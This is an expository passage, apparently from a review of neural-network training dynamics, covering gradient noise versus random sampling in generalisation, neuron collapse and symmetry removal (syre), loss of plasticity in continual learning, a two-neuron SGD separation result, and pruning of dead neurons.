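Gradient training helped a lot with 30 images and much less with 600. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this difference reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used methods from molecular physics on larger datasets. Yang and colleagues found that typical random fits were often as good as highly tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared for wide enough networks.

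Full-batch training had a higher average accuracy than mini-batch training in all three rows of the table, and in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size that Pakman and colleagues tried. Many of these differences are within the spread between runs, and the networks were trained with Adam and their weights could take only two values. Still, batch noise was not the source of any advantage that gradient training had over random sampling here.

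Theoretical results are also mixed. In matrix factorisation, randomly drawn networks that fit the training data provably generalise worse as the network gets wider, so gradient descent beats them, but they generalise better as it gets deeper. In deep linear networks, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) drew 1,000 random networks with a training loss below 0.01 and found that they generalised once they had as many training examples as its theorem requires.

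### The architecture's preference for simple functions

The same counting argument may explain why random networks generalise at all. A function that needs few neurons can be produced by many more weight settings than one that needs them all. Pakman and colleagues review evidence that the probability of drawing a function at random falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. In one study they describe, changing the networks to weaken this bias toward simple functions also made them generalise worse.

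Zhang and Louis tested a generalisation bound, published by Valle-Pérez and Louis in 2020, that rests on this preference alone. The bound depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data, so it gives the same value whatever the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. For ResNet-50 it still ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and tracked how the error falls with more data. They computed the probability with an approximation that cannot capture how networks learn new features. Even so, the bound got the order right without including gradient noise, which suggests that the order doesn't depend on that noise.

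A comparison of optimisers supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the image classifier VGG13 with eleven gradient methods and two that do not follow the gradient. The results differed, but every network generalised far better than a linear model.

### What noise may still add

Gradient noise may still contribute to generalisation, on top of the biases a network already has. The random-sampling experiments used at most 600 images, and nobody can yet run them on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The noise can matter a great deal when the architecture does not favour the right answer strongly enough. SGD beat full-batch gradient descent by a wide margin in sparse regression with diagonal networks, and random label changes made a ResNet-18 slightly more accurate.

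A smaller network is only one source of those gains. In the linear teacher-student model, the benefit came from dropping spurious signals, which a neuron count can't distinguish from real ones. In image classifiers, having fewer independent neurons is only correlated with higher accuracy.

Width is harder for the size argument to explain. If SGD shrinks a wide network to the size of a narrow one, the two should do about equally well, but in practice the wide one often does better. The extra neurons might help SGD find a good small network, even if it later discards most of them. This fits a result from Peleg and Hein. Their narrowest network generalised well when they trained it on 400 images instead of a few dozen, so good weights existed at that width. With the smaller training sets, SGD did not find them, but it did better in wider networks.

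## Lost signals and slow learning of new tasks

Collapse is harmful when a network loses neurons it still needs. Noise that removes spurious signals can also remove real ones, and SGD can settle at a local maximum of the loss, where a neuron has learned nothing. A network that fits its first task well may also have too few distinct neurons left to learn a second task.

### Features that the network never learns

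Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) showed in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* that a network gets little gradient signal about some of its features near a state that one of its mirror symmetries leaves unchanged. For example, if both weights of the neuron $f(x) = a\tanh(wx)$ are zero and each moves by a small amount ε, the output changes by only about $\varepsilon^2x$. Away from this dead state, the same move generally changes the output in proportion to ε. Near it, the gradient therefore carries almost no information about what the neuron could contribute, and training proceeds as if the neuron's features did not exist.

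Ziyin and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, starting with some of the neurons identical. The networks stayed trapped in this state under both SGD and Adam, and how well they could fit the data depended on how many distinct neurons they started with.

Their remedy, which they call *syre* (for "symmetry removal"), takes one line of code. Where ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, syre pulls each weight towards its own small random value, which stays fixed throughout training. With these values collected in $\theta_0$, the training objective is

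$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,|\theta - \theta_0|^2.$$

At a dead neuron, the penalty now pushes the weights away from zero with strength $\lambda\theta_0$, and two duplicated neurons drift apart because the penalty pulls them toward different random values. Ziyin and colleagues proved that this removes every mirror symmetry with probability one, however small the random values are, if the original loss has countably many such symmetries. For networks with continuous families of symmetries, such as rotations, the decay strength must also differ slightly from weight to weight.

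The size of the random values still matters in practice. In the one-direction model with an outward push of 0.5 and decay of 0.6, a typical weight falls to two billionths of its starting value after 200 units of training time. If the decay instead pulls the weight towards 0.001, the weight settles at $0.6 \times 0.001/0.1 = 0.006$. The neuron then needs only about a quarter as long to grow back to size 1 if the data later start to favour it.

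In ordinary image classification, ResNet-18 reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with syre as without it, as long as the random values were small. Syre helped when the signal was weak compared with the weight decay. When Ziyin and colleagues scaled down the handwritten digits or raised the weight decay, an ordinary four-layer network became low rank and lost a lot of accuracy, while the network with syre held up much better.

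Another test used SimCLR, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Practitioners usually discard the last layers of such a network because the features before them work better. On CIFAR-100, 70% of the directions in the final features had almost no variance, and a simple classifier trained on those features scored 22.2%. Syre eliminated these low-variance directions and raised accuracy to between 30.7% and 32.5%. Features from the earlier layer scored 46.8% under ordinary training. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that symmetry explains about half of the difference between the layers, though these figures put it closer to 40%.

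These gains mostly concern collapse caused by weight decay. Syre should also counter collapse from gradient noise, because the noise fades near a dead neuron while the push from the penalty does not. Ziyin and colleagues don't recommend removing all symmetry regardless of the task, since a network with none may overfit.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks after long training on old ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, where a network does badly on old examples. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated loss of plasticity by splitting ImageNet into a long sequence of tasks, in each of which a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network.

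The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, or worse. An earlier version, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and then added five more at a time, keeping the old ones. At first this network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes, but once it had seen all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's. Meanwhile, the number of its neurons that were active on less than 1% of inputs grew substantially, and the other neurons' responses became less varied.

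The decline can happen even when the task stays the same. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the network's neurons had gone dormant. (In reinforcement learning the data change as the agent's behaviour changes, so the network never trains on a fixed dataset.)

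This looks like the harm we would expect from stochastic collapse, but the remedies suggest several causes. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, which like weight decay keeps weights small, reduced the problem in many cases. So did Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights, worked best. Dropout made the problem worse even though it can make identical neurons differ, so duplication can't be the whole explanation.

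Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before networks fail on a new task, the loss becomes nearly flat in most directions at the start of that task, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. They also list dead neurons, falling feature rank and steadily growing weights as causes proposed in earlier work.

Ziyin and colleagues also tested syre by training a small convolutional network on ten versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled in a different way. The ordinary network's rank and test accuracy fell from task to task, but the network with syre kept both. In the robot task with changing friction, PPO with syre kept its rank and performed better than PPO with weight decay alone.

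### Two neurons that SGD cannot separate

Joudaki and colleagues proved that exact copies of a neuron stay copies, but ordinary training only brings neurons close together. Zhao and colleagues asked whether two close neurons can separate again when the task changes.

Zhao and colleagues use the network $f(x) = a_1\sigma(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$, where σ is the ReLU function. It has six weights and no biases. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 2. In the first task the label is $\sigma(x_1)$, which a single neuron pointing along the first axis can compute. In the second task the label is the point's distance from the centre. Two parallel neurons act like one and can't get their loss (half the mean squared error) below 0.59 on this task, while two neurons pointing in opposite directions reach 0.19. Zhao and colleagues count a network as recovered when its loss falls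 to 0.4, which it can only do by separating its neurons.

During the first task, the angle δ between the neurons shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$ with weight decay, but only like $1/t$ without it. After the switch to the second task, the angle keeps shrinking at rate λ on inputs that activate both neurons or neither. Inputs that activate only one neuron lie in thin wedges and make up a fraction δ/π of the total. Averaged over all inputs, these wedges add $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ to the growth rate of the angle, which easily outweighs the decay.

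Gradient flow follows this average. With λ = 1/20 and a first task of length $T = 400$, the angle shrinks by a factor of about $e^{20}$ and then has to grow back at a rate of $2/\pi - \lambda \approx 0.587$. That takes about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2/\pi - \lambda} = \frac{20}{0.587} \approx 34$$

units of time. In the simulation, gradient descent on the average loss reached 0.4 after 34.4 units, or about 34,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

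Under SGD, a batch of $b$ inputs contains $b\delta/\pi$ of these useful inputs on average. Since the angle shrinks by a factor of about $1-\eta\lambda$ per step until one turns up, the expected number over all future batches is a geometric series:

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{\pi}\left(1 + (1-\eta\lambda) + (1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{b\,\delta}{\pi\lambda\eta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues call $b\delta/\eta$ the disagreement budget. At the end of the first task in the simulated run, the angle was $1.67 \times 10^{-8}$. With batches of 16 and η = 0.001, the expected number of useful inputs is 0.0017, so SGD has about one chance in 600 of ever drawing one. Training for longer hardly helps, because 63% of that chance falls within the first 20 units of time. A batch of about 9,400 would raise the expected number to one.

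They also proved a lower bound for SGD that starts the second task from the weights gradient flow reached on the first. To recover with a fixed probability, SGD needs at least on the order of $e^{\lambda T}$ samples in total, and batches of at least on the order of $\eta e^{\lambda T}$. For λT = 20, the sample requirement is about $5 \times 10^8$, up to constants the proof does not specify. SGD with batches of 16 would draw only about 550,000 samples in the time gradient flow takes to recover. The bound holds for training times up to an exponential in 1/η. Even meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee recovery, because drawing a useful input sometimes fails to separate the neurons.

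The simulations are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues trained 64 networks on the first task with SGD for different lengths of time, then trained each on the second task with either gradient descent or SGD. The table shows how many recovered within 200 units of time.

| Length of first task | Gradient descent | SGD, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 64 | 59 |
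| 300 | 64 | 20 |
| 400 | 64 | 7 |

The seven runs that recovered after the longest first task had started with their two neurons pointing in nearly opposite directions. In each, one neuron became so small that its direction barely moved, so the two never became parallel. In a separate test starting from an angle of 0.0001 with η = 0.01, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%.

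### Why this is not stochastic collapse

In stochastic collapse, a small enough learning rate weakens the noise until the outward push can overcome it. Here, weight decay pulls the two neurons together at rate λ whatever the learning rate, and the outward push is missing from almost every batch. Whether the neurons separate depends on how close the first task brought them.

A lower learning rate helps SGD because SGD then draws more samples per unit of time, but a slightly longer first task cancels the gain. Halving η doubles the budget, and weight decay halves it again in $\ln 2/\lambda \approx 14$ units of time. In the simulations, the length of first task after which half the networks recovered rose from 242 to 295 as η fell from 0.004 to 0.00025, or about 13 units for each of the four halvings.

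Useful inputs are also rare, and each one makes the gap between the neurons jump by an amount on the order of η/b. In the example, this jump is thousands of times the gap, whereas the theory of Chen and colleagues assumes noise that shrinks in proportion to the gap.

Two controls support the explanation. From an angle of 0.00001, with η = 0.01 and batches of 16, only 4% of runs recovered within 1,000 units of time. When Zhao and colleagues switched off weight decay for the second task, the wedges stayed open and 98% recovered. With weight decay on, they then added random noise with a scale of one millionth to the weights after every step. When the noise was independent for each neuron, 89% of runs recovered, compared with 5% when it was identical for both neurons.

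This is a reason to be careful with weight decay as a remedy for lost plasticity. It helped the networks of Dohare and colleagues, probably by stopping their weights from growing, but here it traps the two neurons. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values, or adding independent noise as Shrink and Perturb does, should avoid the trap. Counting dead neurons would not reveal the problem, because each of the two neurons is active on half of all inputs throughout.

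The proof covers only two neurons without biases, two specially chosen tasks, and a set of starting weights that a standard normal draw lands in about 1% of the time. Part of the argument carries over to practical networks, because the fraction δ/π is the same in any number of dimensions if the inputs have no preferred direction. But in a wide network, other neurons can learn the new task, so a stuck pair may not matter. With a smooth activation such as GELU, the sharp wedge becomes a gradual transition, and nobody has worked out how often SGD would sample it. The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how much it contributes to the declines that Dohare and colleagues measured.

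### Pruning networks that have partly emptied themselves

Deleting dead neurons makes a network smaller without hurting its performance on the current task. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) built a pruning method on this in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*. They first studied how ReLU neurons die during training, counting a neuron as dead if it outputs zero on the whole training set. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the number of dead neurons jumped early in training, and more neurons died with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Chen and colleagues had expected the same batch-size trend but did not find it when they counted distinct neurons in their image classifiers.

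They isolated the role of noise in a small network trained on 10,000 digit images. At each step they subtracted the full-batch gradient from the gradient on a single example, so that only the noise moved the weights. About as many neurons died as under ordinary SGD. When they replaced this noise with normally distributed noise on all the weights, far fewer died, because the normally distributed noise kept reviving dead neurons, which SGD's own noise can't do.

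This is closer to a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero than to noise that fades as a weight nears zero. If a walk starts at distance $w_0$ from zero and the noise has built up a variance $V$, the chance that it has not yet stopped is $\operatorname{erf}(w_0/\sqrt{2V})$. Once the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, $\sqrt{V}$, is ten times the starting distance, only 8% of walks are still going.

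Most neurons that die during training stay dead. With Adam, over 99% of the neurons that died at some point were dead at the end of training. With SGD and momentum, about 75% were, and most revivals came when the learning rate dropped.

Their method, Demon Pruning, speeds up the process. It adds a little random noise to the weights of live neurons and a penalty on the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. The penalty grows and then fades during training. Every 1,000 steps, the method deletes dead neurons. The table compares its test accuracy with that of two other methods that delete whole neurons early in training, using ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Adam. The unpruned network scored 74.98%.

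| Weights removed | Demon Pruning | EarlySNAP | EarlyCroP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | 71.52% | 68.67% | 68.26% |
| About 90% | 66.34% | 63.80% | 64.20% |

Demon Pruning removed 80% of the weights by deleting only 62% of the neurons, because each weight connects two neurons and is removed when either one is deleted. Training took 81% of the usual time at the lower level of pruning and 61% at the higher. In the version published in 2025, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues report training up to 3.56 times as fast.

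Accuracy fell by 3.5 points in one case and 8.6 in the other, so the network was using much of what the penalty removed. Demon Pruning's lead also depends on the optimiser. With SGD and momentum, it did about as well as the other methods on ResNet-18 and worse on a heavily pruned VGG-16. Noise matters less than the penalty in this method, since Dufort-Labbé and colleagues prune more by strengthening the penalty.

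*DNR-Pruning* (Wang and Jiang, 2025) also tracks dying neurons during training to decide how much of a convolutional network to prune, and reports better results than earlier methods that adapt to sparsity. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) models groups of neurons as competing populations and gets sparse networks under mild weight decay without a pruning schedule.

Language models can lose many neurons without obvious harm. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), models trained with an L1 penalty to make their activations sparse ended up with more than 30% of their feed-forward neurons inactive over a whole training step of about a million tokens. They did not perform clearly worse on later tests. The researchers still wanted fewer dead neurons, because reviving some might let the models become sparser before accuracy suffers.
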